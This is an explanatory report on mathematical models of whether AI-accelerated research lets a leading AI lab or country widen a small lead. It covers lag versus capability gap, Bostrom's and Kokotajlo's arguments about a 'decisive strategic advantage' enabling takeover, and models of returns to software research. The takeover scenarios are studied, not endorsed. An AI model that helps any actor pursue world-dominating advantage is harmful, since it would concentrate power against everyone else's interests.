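# Formal models of how AI-accelerated research compounds a small lead between labs

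## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop advanced AI use it in their own research, so the company with the better AI also has better tools for building the next version. Its lead over a rival may therefore widen even if it has no other advantage. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters have modeled this process mathematically. In the simplest case, two labs do the same research on the same number of chips, one is three months ahead, and AI does a growing share of the work at both. The question is whether that lead grows.

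AI research has already begun to speed up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to AP (2026), which reported on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This finding covers only one lab, and whether a lab pulls away from its rivals depends on how fast they move in the same months.

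The leader is the developer with the more capable AI at a given date, and the follower is the one behind it. The lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current capability.

### How AI help becomes faster research

AI research is partly science and partly engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. It divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments for training.

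In mid-2025, AI helped most with engineering. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that they had used internal tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built by hand. Researchers at such companies also often start using a new model before its public release. This matters in a race between labs because a follower cannot buy a model that the leader has not yet released.

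This work produces software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods. A lab can raise its capability by buying more chips, but software progress lets it get more from the chips it has. The software level, written A, is how much AI capability a lab gets from a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers often measure better methods by how much computing power they save. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in "effective compute" between an older model and a newer, better one as the factor by which a team would have had to scale up computing power to match the newer model with the older algorithms. The team is assumed to have about three months to adapt to the larger scale. This growth includes both added computing power and better software. Suppose the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half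 as much for the same performance. Effective compute has then risen fourfold, of which software contributed a factor of two, so A has doubled.

The growth rate, g, is the proportional growth of A per year. At g = 0.7 the software level doubles about once a year, and at g = 1.4 about every six months.

The models represent AI help as a research speedup, which is how many times faster AI research runs with AI help than without it. At a speedup of 3, a lab does a year of unaided research in four months. The speedup is easy to overstate because people tend to notice the speed of single tasks. In a survey of AI use at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of respondents' output, because people with a fast tool take on extra tasks that were not worth doing before. A later note by METR (2026) on Anthropic's researchers lists similar reasons not to infer research progress directly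 from the volume of code. AI-written code may be more than twice as long for the same function. Some of it may also be written over twenty times faster but be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code.

The work AI cannot do also limits the overall speedup, a constraint computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a lab's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, a speedup of 1.8. If a follower's tool does the same half only five times faster, its speedup is 1.7. The leader's tool is twice as fast, but the leader's research runs only 9 percent faster than the follower's. Better tools therefore give a lab only a weak advantage when humans still do a large part of the work.

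In this report, a model is a rule for how capability changes over time. It takes the current software level, A, and the research effort, and returns a growth rate, g. Applying the rule repeatedly traces a path. When AI contributes to the research, A affects the research speedup, the speedup affects g, and g determines the next value of A.

Opinions differ widely about the right rule. Toner and colleagues describe four pictures held by people at their workshop. In one, the productivity boost from AI climbs from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, as faster progress removes each bottleneck in turn. In another, automation advances just as steadily, but capabilities level off because each round of research yields too little to drive the next. In the other two, humans remain in the process, either because some tasks are hard to automate and limit the pace, or because progress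 keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement in advance, since people on each side can explain contrary evidence as temporary.

### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

The idea of a machine that builds better machines goes back at least to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a human. Good's remark concerned one machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed rivals at length in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and began by comparing two durations.

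Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to strongly superhuman AI, with the usual gap between competing projects. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks and slow if it takes many years or decades, with a moderate range in between. To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies over which great powers competed in the twentieth century. The nearest rival was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Lags of a few months to a few years are therefore typical. Because a fast takeoff is shorter than that, the leader would probably finish it before anyone else had started. A slow takeoff would last long enough for several projects to go through it side by side.

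There are only six cases, and all are heavy military or space hardware. Bostrom grants that software might be a closer analogy to AI, but he found it hard to give clear examples because developers release software in increments.

Bostrom also corrects the comparison between the lag and the length of the takeoff. He looks at how far apart the projects are at the end of the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three very fast ones after AI has taken over most of its own improvement, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader finishes at month 12, but the follower doesn't reach its fast phase until month 15. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a "decisive strategic advantage", enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination, even though the lag was shorter than the takeoff.

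The story is based on the rule that a system's rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. In Bostrom's numerical example, outside effort alone doubles the system's capability every 18 months. At the "crossover" point, the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else together, and its contribution then grows with its capability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability in the equation becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover, so the rule must fail before then.

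The example can be extended to a second project. If a follower progresses by the same rule three months behind the leader, and neither copies the other, the lag stays at three months but the gap in capability grows. The leader is 12 percent more capable than the follower when the leader reaches crossover, 2.1 times as capable fifteen months after crossover, and 4.2 times as capable seventeen months after crossover.

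The result of that calculation depends heavily on the assumption of no copying. Bostrom compares imitation to a headwind that slows the leading cyclist but spares those behind, unless they drop too far back to be sheltered. Similarly, a lab that is far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries at all.

Katja Grace (2014) raised a different difficulty in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book. Before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that very fast changes in capability would favour a single winner, especially if they came as a surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

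### Can a lead be decisive if progress is gradual?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument and denied that it makes everyone safe from a single winner. The starting point was a slogan of Christiano's, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument then needs these premises:

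- On several occasions in the last 300 years, one nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
- If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as those 30 years were.
- Leads of that size are common in technology, and a project can hold on to one for a few years, because leaks, spying and the pressure to earn money will not speed up as much as research does.

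For the last of these, Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, and that DeepMind had gone years without making a profit. He concluded that, given a gradual takeoff, there is a chance of 30 percent or more that one project gets into a position to take over.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the objection that one project would have to out-innovate all the others combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them for all projects to use or hoards them for its own use. The leader therefore needs only the largest private hoard, and its lead grows if it adds to that hoard slightly faster than the runner-up adds to its own.

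In Kokotajlo's illustrative story, the leader's one-year lead shrinks to six months through spying, sales and leaks. In the post, those six months equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But a speedup of 10 to 100 would turn six months into only 5 to 50 years, and reaching 30 years would take a speedup of 60. The case is therefore weaker at the slow end of the range than it looks.

The replies focused on hoarding. Christiano expected computing power, energy, data and ordinary software to drive most progress, with rare insights playing a smaller part. He argued that a project needs all of these from the rest of the economy and has to sell something to pay for them, so one that keeps its inventions to itself has less money, buys less computing power and falls behind rivals that license theirs to each other. Kokotajlo thought this was true only in the long run, since rich investors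 can fund a project for years. Another commenter argued that imitation would erode a lead anyway, as it did with battleships. Once a new type appeared, every navy with the shipyards to build it switched over, and the race started again with no navy ahead.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew the central argument because it had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as a lead in time. He came to regard this as the real mistake, and none of these critics had found it. If a follower finds 30 ideas a year, a hoard of 90 ideas gives a three-year lead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the same hoard gives a lead of less than four months, and keeping a three-year lead takes 900 ideas.

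Two cases from the review show that a leader's advantage depends heavily on where its ideas come from. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but its lead in time stays fixed, just as two identical cars that start accelerating three seconds apart get farther apart in distance but stay three seconds apart in time. If instead 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help every project equally, its lead in ideas still grows slightly but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument came close to supporting the opposite of the original, at least where many projects share in the progress. Kokotajlo kept the claims that a short lead could be decisive and that such leads are common.

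### What the later models add

In the toy model, a project's rate of discovery is proportional to the ideas it can use. A reader of the review asked what happens if ideas become harder to find, which Kokotajlo had not tried to model. Later work includes this and several other forces. Self-acceleration is the loop already described, in which a higher software level speeds up research, which raises the software level further. Harder ideas counteract this, since each improvement takes more research than the last and the leader reaches the difficult ones first. Shared tools help a follower that can do its research with models the leader has released. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from leader to follower through publications, people who change jobs, leaks and theft. Strategic effort is how much the labs choose to spend on research, which may depend on how far ahead or behind they are.

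Some of these models treat the two developers as companies and others treat them as countries; a report from RAND, a US policy research organisation, uses two blocs. The mathematics is the same, because the equations contain only two levels of capability and whatever passes between them, but the right inputs depend on the kind of developer. Bostrom's lags and Kokotajlo's 30 years both come from states. One of Kokotajlo's readers noted that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so a lead that would let a great power dominate might do much less for a company. Christiano, who doubted the argument for companies, found it quite believable that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

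## Measuring a lead in months and in capability

A lead can shrink in months while it grows in capability, though people often treat the two measures as interchangeable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives both figures for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026 these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's combined measure of model capability.

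### Four measures of a lead

Suppose the leader's software level is 8, the follower's is 4, and both double every year.

- The lag is 12 months, because the leader was at 4 a year ago.
- The capability ratio is 8 divided by 4, or 2. Its natural logarithm is the capability gap, x, which is 0.69. At x = 0 the labs are level, and every 0.69 added to x doubles the ratio.
- The absolute difference is 8 minus 4, or 4 units.
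- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach 8 if the leader stopped there. Here it is 12 months, the same as the lag.

A year later the levels are 16 and 8. The absolute difference has doubled, but the lag, the ratio and the catch-up time have not changed. The absolute difference always rises when both labs grow exponentially at the same rate, so it is a poor guide to whether a lead is compounding. The difference is more useful on an index like Epoch AI's, which has recently risen in roughly a straight line.

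Economists face the same choice of measures when they compare incomes. In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, Sicherl (1987) proposed measuring inequality in years as well as in percentages. In one example, men's average wage in 1976 was 37 percent higher than women's, and women in 1976 earned what men had earned in 1969, a lag of seven years. If growth is steady, dividing the natural logarithm of the wage ratio by the growth rate gives the lag, so a seven-year lag implies that men's wages grew by about 4.5 percent a year. At 9 percent a year, the same 37 percent gap would have been a lag of three and a half years.

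If two labs grow steadily at the same rate, x equals g times the lag in years. With a six-month lag and g = 0.7, x is 0.35 and the leader is 42 percent more capable. With the same lag and g = 1.4, x is 0.7 and the leader is twice as capable.

Sicherl also separates the catch-up time from the time a follower needs to draw level with a leader that keeps growing. Suppose the leader is 42 percent ahead and grows at 0.7 a year, while the follower grows at 0.8. The follower would reach the leader's current level in about five months, but it would need three and a half years to draw level if the leader kept growing, because the gap closes only at the difference between the two growth rates, 0.1 a year.

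### Why the lag stays constant

Suppose each lab's growth rate depends only on its own software level, and the same rule applies to both labs. Their chips are fixed, neither copies the other, and the rule doesn't change with the date. The follower trails the leader by a lag L.

1. The follower's level today is the level the leader had L months ago. The rule therefore gives the follower the growth rate that the leader had then.
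2. With the same level and the same growth rate, the follower takes the same next step as the leader did, L months later.
3. This holds for every later step too, so the follower retraces the leader's whole path and L never changes.

In symbols, if A(t) is the leader's software level at date t, the follower's level is A(t − L). The capability gap is then

x(t) = ln A(t) − ln A(t − L).

Since g is the rate at which ln A rises, x is the leader's growth rate summed over the last L months. Its rate of change is

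dx/dt = g(t) − g(t − L).

The capability gap therefore widens when the leader is growing faster than it was L months earlier. It stays the same if growth is steady and narrows if growth slows. Self-acceleration can make a lead compound in capability, but under these assumptions it doesn't lengthen the lag, because the follower has equally good research tools L months after the leader does.

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If a follower retraced Anthropic's path at a constant six-month lag, the capability gap between them would roughly double after six months of the faster growth.

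*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, makes the same comparison for national economies. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. The paper then considers a rule under which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another and initially grows at 2 percent a year while the smaller one grows at 1 percent. After 40 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller, but the smaller one is still 50 years behind, as it was at the start.

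The lag has another convenient property, which is that it doesn't depend on the scale. If researchers stretch the top of a capability index, they change the difference in points, but not the date on which the leader passed the follower's present level. Whether a gap widens, on the other hand, can depend on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A four-month lag is worth 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one. (The measured gap of 8 points for open models is larger still, probably because scores jump when a lab releases a new model and don't follow a smooth line.)

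Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four measures of capability and found it on three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which Epoch AI built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. A follower with a constant time lag would fall further behind on the three accelerating measures and stay the same number of points behind on the fourth. The evidence from the fourth is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models.

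### A constant lag between countries

The same mechanism appears in work on how AI might affect poor countries. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI speeds up growth in the richest economies and that poorer economies get the same boost some years later. Coefficient Giving argues that these two assumptions are enough for the income gap to widen as long as the boost is spreading.

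*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) shows how to convert a cost disadvantage into a lag in years. In the model, firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than people, and the cost of machines falls steadily. In a poorer country, machines cost more to install and run and labor is cheaper, so firms automate each task later. If machines are at a tenfold cost disadvantage there and their cost halves every three years, closing the gap takes a little over three halvings, a lag of about ten years.

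Latham-Proença then compares two paths for the same developing economy, one where the AI boost starts immediately and one where it starts ten years later. In the central case, the boost to annual growth rises from zero to 16 percentage points over 15 years. The logarithm of the income ratio between the two paths is the boost summed over the previous ten years, just as x is the growth rate summed over the lag. The ratio rises until year 25, when the delayed path gets the full boost. From then on, income on the early path is 4.95 times income on the delayed path.

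The gap between the early and late paths widens if the boost keeps growing, but closes if the boost fades, because the late path still receives the boost after the early path has stopped receiving it.

The factor of 4.95 depends on a final growth rate of 18 percent, which Latham-Proença took from another economic model of full automation and uses as an illustration rather than an estimate. If machines took over only half of the tasks that people now do, growth would reach 7.7 percent, and the final ratio would be about 1.8. The lag also depends on how fast machine costs fall. If they halved twice as fast, the lag would shrink to five years, and with the same final boost the ratio would settle at 2.2.

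A single lag also can't describe a follower that never reaches the leader's level. Latham-Proença notes that poorer countries have historically used new technologies less intensively, as well as later. If the difference in intensity is permanent, it can't be expressed as a number of years. The same would be true of a lab whose capability stalled below the leader's.

### A worked example with an 18-month takeoff

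Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether rival countries could agree to pause AI development, and gives a law for the leader's progress that is simple enough to work through by hand. Capability, F, is an index. It is 0 when AI can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The law is

speed of F = research productivity of the current model × square root of research compute.

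Research productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve.

Gan sets the scale so that the whole passage takes 18 months, a number taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The forecasting group uses the number as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. The results below show how the measures behave and aren't a forecast.

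Dividing the law by research productivity and summing over time gives the leader's path, with t in months from the date when F = 0:

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1).

The leader's index is 0.10 after six months, 0.29 after twelve and 1 after eighteen. It rises from 0.5 to 1 in about the last three months.

Because compute in this law depends on the date, a follower that starts six months behind and copies nothing stays six months behind only if it always has the compute that the leader had six months earlier, which is half of the leader's current compute. In that case, the gap on the index still grows from 0.058 at the start to 0.71 at month 18.

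Research productivity rises tenfold from one end of this index to the other, so a difference on the index can also be expressed as a ratio. At the start, the leader's models are 14 percent more productive at research than the follower's with the same compute. At month 18, they are about five times as productive.

### A shrinking lag with a widening gap

The outcome changes if the two labs have equal compute at every date and that compute grows over time. The follower then reaches each level of capability with more compute than the leader had at that level. At first, the follower needs one month to make progress that took the leader 1.4 months, so the lag shrinks.

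*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how rapid compute growth helps a lab that starts late. A lab that starts a year late has four times the compute the leader had at the same stage. It can retrace the leader's path exactly by putting one eighth of its compute into capability research, where the leader used half. If it also puts in half, it moves faster than the leader did.

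With equal compute, 10^(−F) falls by the same amount at both labs in any given month, so the difference between them stays at its starting value of 0.144. At month 18 the leader's value is 0.1, so the follower's is 0.244. This puts the follower at F = 0.61, a level the leader reached at month 16.1. The lag has fallen from 6 months to about 1.9, but the gap on the index has grown from 0.058 to 0.39.

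| Month | Leader's capability | Gap if the lag stays at 6 months | Lag with equal compute (months) | Gap with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 6.0 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.9 | 0.39 |

The gap widens because the leader has better models, which make its research faster, even though both labs have the same compute on any given day. Equal compute makes the gap smaller than it would be with a constant lag, but the gap still grows.

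The result is similar if the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18. With equal compute, the lag falls from six months to about 0.6, and the capability gap rises from 0.016 to 0.14. The result depends on better models making research faster. If research productivity were the same at every level of capability, equal compute would give both labs the same speed, and the gap would not change.

The catch-up time falls along with the lag. Gan calculates how long a follower that copies nothing would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped advancing. At the start, when the follower is six months behind, it would need 6.0 months with the compute the leader had six months earlier, or 4.4 months with equal compute. (A follower that had relied mostly on copying would take longer, because it would have less left to copy as it came closer.) By month 18, the follower with equal compute would need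 only 1.7 months, although the gap on the index is more than six times as wide as at the start.

Throughout this example, the lead shrinks in months while growing in capability. The rival's catch-up time has become much shorter, so the leader could safely pause for much less time than before, even though the gap between what their models can do is larger than ever.

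## How returns to software research decide whether the gap widens

When one lab follows the same path as another, a fixed time behind, the gap between them widens if the leader is growing faster now than it was when it was at the follower's current level. This depends on whether better software speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down.

### A toy model

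Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy model of a lab whose research is fully automated. At first, the lab's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last.

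Suppose each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months, so the model implies infinite progress by then. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is a factor of two because the number of researchers doubles each time.

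Suppose a second lab does exactly the same two months later in both versions. In the accelerating version, the leader has twice as many researchers as the follower at month 2, four times as many at month 5.5 and sixteen times as many at month 7. In the fizzling version, the follower catches up two months after each of the leader's doublings, and the labs stay level until the leader doubles again. These level periods last 1 month, then 2.5, then 4.75.

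### The law of motion

Economists use a more general law with the same two effects, which goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI in three steps.

1. The growth rate of the software level depends on research effort, E, and on the software level already reached:

 g = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

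If lambda (λ) is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent. Beta (β) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to A. This is clearest when better software makes AI cheaper to run, since the same chips then run proportionally more researchers. If software makes each AI system more capable instead, one has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

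3. Putting A in place of E gives

 g = c × A^(λ − β) = c × A^p

 where c is a constant and p is the acceleration exponent. Each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^p.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same exponent but notes that the law describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord sees this as something of a lower bound, because a lab could also use its research to make the AI smarter.

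### Why r above 1 means p above 0

Forethought states the condition for acceleration in terms of the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When λ = 1, summing the growth in the law over time shows that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research input. Once the starting level no longer matters, doubling that input doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times and r = 1/β. For other values of λ, the same reasoning gives r = λ/β as long as research effort grows at a steady rate.

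The acceleration exponent can therefore be written as

p = λ − β = β × (r − 1).

Since β is positive, p is above zero exactly when r is above 1. Doubling A doubles the research workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, r is 1.4 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 32 percent. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is also 1.4, but each doubling raises it by 15 percent. In Forethought's examples, which take λ = 1, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 63 percent as long if r is 3.

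Published estimates of r, the returns to software research, fall on both sides of 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the model highly simplistic and the evidence inconclusive, but still treats returns above 1 as plausible enough to prepare for.

### Two identical labs

If both labs obey this law with the same chips and copy nothing from each other, the capability gap x changes at the rate

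dx/dt = c × (A_leader^p − A_follower^p).

The leader's software level is higher, so the gap widens if p is positive, stays the same if p is zero and narrows if p is negative. While the gap is small, dx/dt is approximately p × g × x. With p = 0.3 and a growth rate g of 1.39 a year, x initially grows at about 42 percent a year.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same threshold by following a small difference in capability through successive rounds of AI development. The difference grows if AI's contribution to research outweighs the rising difficulty of research. Burtsev calls the ratio of these two the recursive reproduction number, which equals r under the law used here. In Burtsev's basic model, more spending or more researchers can speed up progress without changing this ratio, so fast progress alone doesn't show that a lead is compounding.

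The law also has an exact solution. If p is positive, A^(−p) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a date T, when A becomes infinite. This is the leader's explosion date. The follower's line is the same but shifted by the lag L, so

A_leader / A_follower = (1 + L / (T − t))^(1/p).

If p is positive, the ratio grows without limit as the date t approaches T. If p is zero, both labs grow exponentially and the ratio stays at e^(gL). If p is negative, growth slows and the ratio falls towards 1. After a long time, the gap x is roughly L / (|p| × t), so it halves when the elapsed time doubles.

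In this example, the follower is three months behind the leader, whose initial growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of six months. The table gives the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Time from start | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0 | p = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.44 |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 1.9 years | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
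| 2.3 years | 65 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 5 years | past the explosion date | 2.9 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

With p = 0.3, the leader's explosion date, when its level becomes infinite, is 2.4 years after the start. The leader's level is only 3.9 times the follower's six months before that date, but about 65 times the follower's when 0.1 years remain. The follower stays three months behind throughout. On the leader's explosion date, the follower's level is about 1,900 times the leader's starting level.

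An r only slightly above 1 makes much less difference. With p = 0.1, the explosion date is more than seven years away and the ratio only doubles in the first five years. For several years, observers would struggle to distinguish this lead from one that isn't compounding.

With p = −0.3, the ratio falls from 1.44 to 1.22 after two years and 1.12 after five, but the absolute difference grows from 0.3 to 1.3 and then to 4.6, measured in units of the leader's starting level. The difference keeps growing as long as p is above −1, because A then gains more units each year even though its percentage growth is falling. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) treats values below −1 as a separate case. Below −1, A gains fewer units each year, and the absolute difference between the labs shrinks.

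### Ceilings and falling returns

Explosive growth cannot continue forever. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained explosive growth a strong assumption, and Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as progress meets computational and physical limits. Forethought expects r to reach zero at the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, but sees no good reason to think this limit is only slightly above the level of the first AI that can automate AI research.

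A ceiling eventually removes the gap. Suppose p = 0.3, as before, but software can't improve beyond 1,000 times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches the ceiling after about 25 months, when it is 7.4 times as capable as the follower. It then stops improving while the follower continues to accelerate. The ratio falls to 3.2 six weeks later, and the labs are level three months after the leader reached the ceiling.

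The height of the ceiling determines how large the gap becomes before it closes. With a ceiling of 30 times the starting level, the leader peaks at 2.3 times the follower's capability, and with a ceiling of a million times, it peaks at about 850 times. In both cases the follower catches up within three months of the leader reaching the ceiling. If progress slows gradually near the limit, the gap also closes gradually. However, a leader that is 850 times as capable as the follower may be able to stop it from catching up.

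The labs also need the same ceiling. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from lower limits, such as the best any neural network could do or the limits of the available training data. A leader that finds a better kind of algorithm may get past a ceiling that still limits the follower.

Returns may also decline long before a lab reaches any ceiling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that accelerating growth may not keep accelerating, because the strength of the feedback can change. They estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

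Suppose p starts at 0.3 and falls by the same amount with every doubling of A, reaching zero when A is 100 times its starting level. The growth rate then peaks at about twice its initial value, and the ratio between the labs peaks at about 2. If p reaches zero only when A is 10,000 times its starting level, the ratio peaks at about 4. The lead compounds for a while in both cases, but the ratio stays far below the 65 in the table.

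### Delays and luck

In the law of motion, better software speeds up research immediately, but a real lab has to train, test and deploy a new model first. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay in the feedback prevents the software level from becoming infinite at a finite date. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates without limit, so the gap widens. But Burtsev's equations imply that a small gap can grow by at most a factor of r during each delay period, however fast the research runs. With r = 1.4 and a delay of three months, a small gap needs at least six months to double.

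Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for one pass around the feedback loop can shrink to nearly zero, and describes a plausible explosion in several phases. Growth begins at a steady human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles at a much faster steady pace, and finally levels off near a ceiling. For two labs on this path, the gap would widen in the second phase, stay wide in the third and close in the last. If the fast pace were ten times the original, a ratio of 1.41 between the labs would rise to 32 and stay there until growth began to slow.

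Li and colleagues add chance by replacing smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. The threshold is still r = 1, but the explosion date becomes uncertain, and the lag between two identical labs is no longer fixed.

This uncertainty can be larger than the lead. In the example with p = 0.3, if each improvement raises A by 10 percent and the two labs' luck is independent, the leader's explosion date has a standard deviation of about three and a half months, compared with a lead of three months. The follower then reaches the explosion first in slightly more than one case in four. If each improvement raises A by only 1 percent, that chance falls to about one in thirty, because good and bad luck largely average out.

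### Before and after full automation

The analysis so far assumes that AI does all the research. Davidson and colleagues also consider a case where AI does a fixed share, f, of research tasks and humans do the rest. In their model, research effort is proportional to A^f if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay constant. Growth speeds up only if f × r is above 1. With r = 1.4, AI would have to do more than 71 percent of the tasks before the leader's better software began to widen the gap.

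This condition changes if the share itself rises as AI improves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research in which AI takes over more and more tasks but never all of them. The usual law implies that a large enough number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore separates two kinds of progress:

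- Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already perform.
- Capability is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all.

Efficiency and capability each have their own returns parameter, and growth accelerates in the long run only if both parameters are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

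How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on how easily the output of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At the ease of substitution Tadepalli assumes, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do raises maximum research output almost sixfold. But a lab gets near that maximum only if its AI also becomes efficient enough to do the other tasks in large quantities. For two otherwise identical labs, whether the gap eventually widens or narrows therefore depends on the lower of the two returns parameters.

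Full automation might also arrive fairly suddenly, once AI can do the last few tasks that still need humans. Forethought's rough guess is that this would shorten the software doubling time from about six months to one or two months. For the length of the lag, only the leader would have fully automated research.

This head start can matter even if r is below 1. Suppose the labs are three months apart, software doubles every six months before automation, and the first doubling afterwards takes one month. With r = 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower when the leader automates its research, and 5.3 times as capable when the follower automates three months later. Nine months after that, the ratio has fallen to 1.7.

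## Estimates of the returns to software research

If two labs have the same chips and copy nothing from each other, the gap between them widens when the returns parameter, r, is above 1. Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because r is defined the same way when humans do it. If the software level and the research input have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the software level's growth rate divided by the input's.

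Forethought estimates r for computer algorithms in general by dividing the growth rate of their efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For the median class of algorithms, efficiency on large datasets rose by 28 percent a year. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of around 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this figure because most programmers don't work on improving algorithms, so their number is a poor measure of research input.

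### Estimates from past progress

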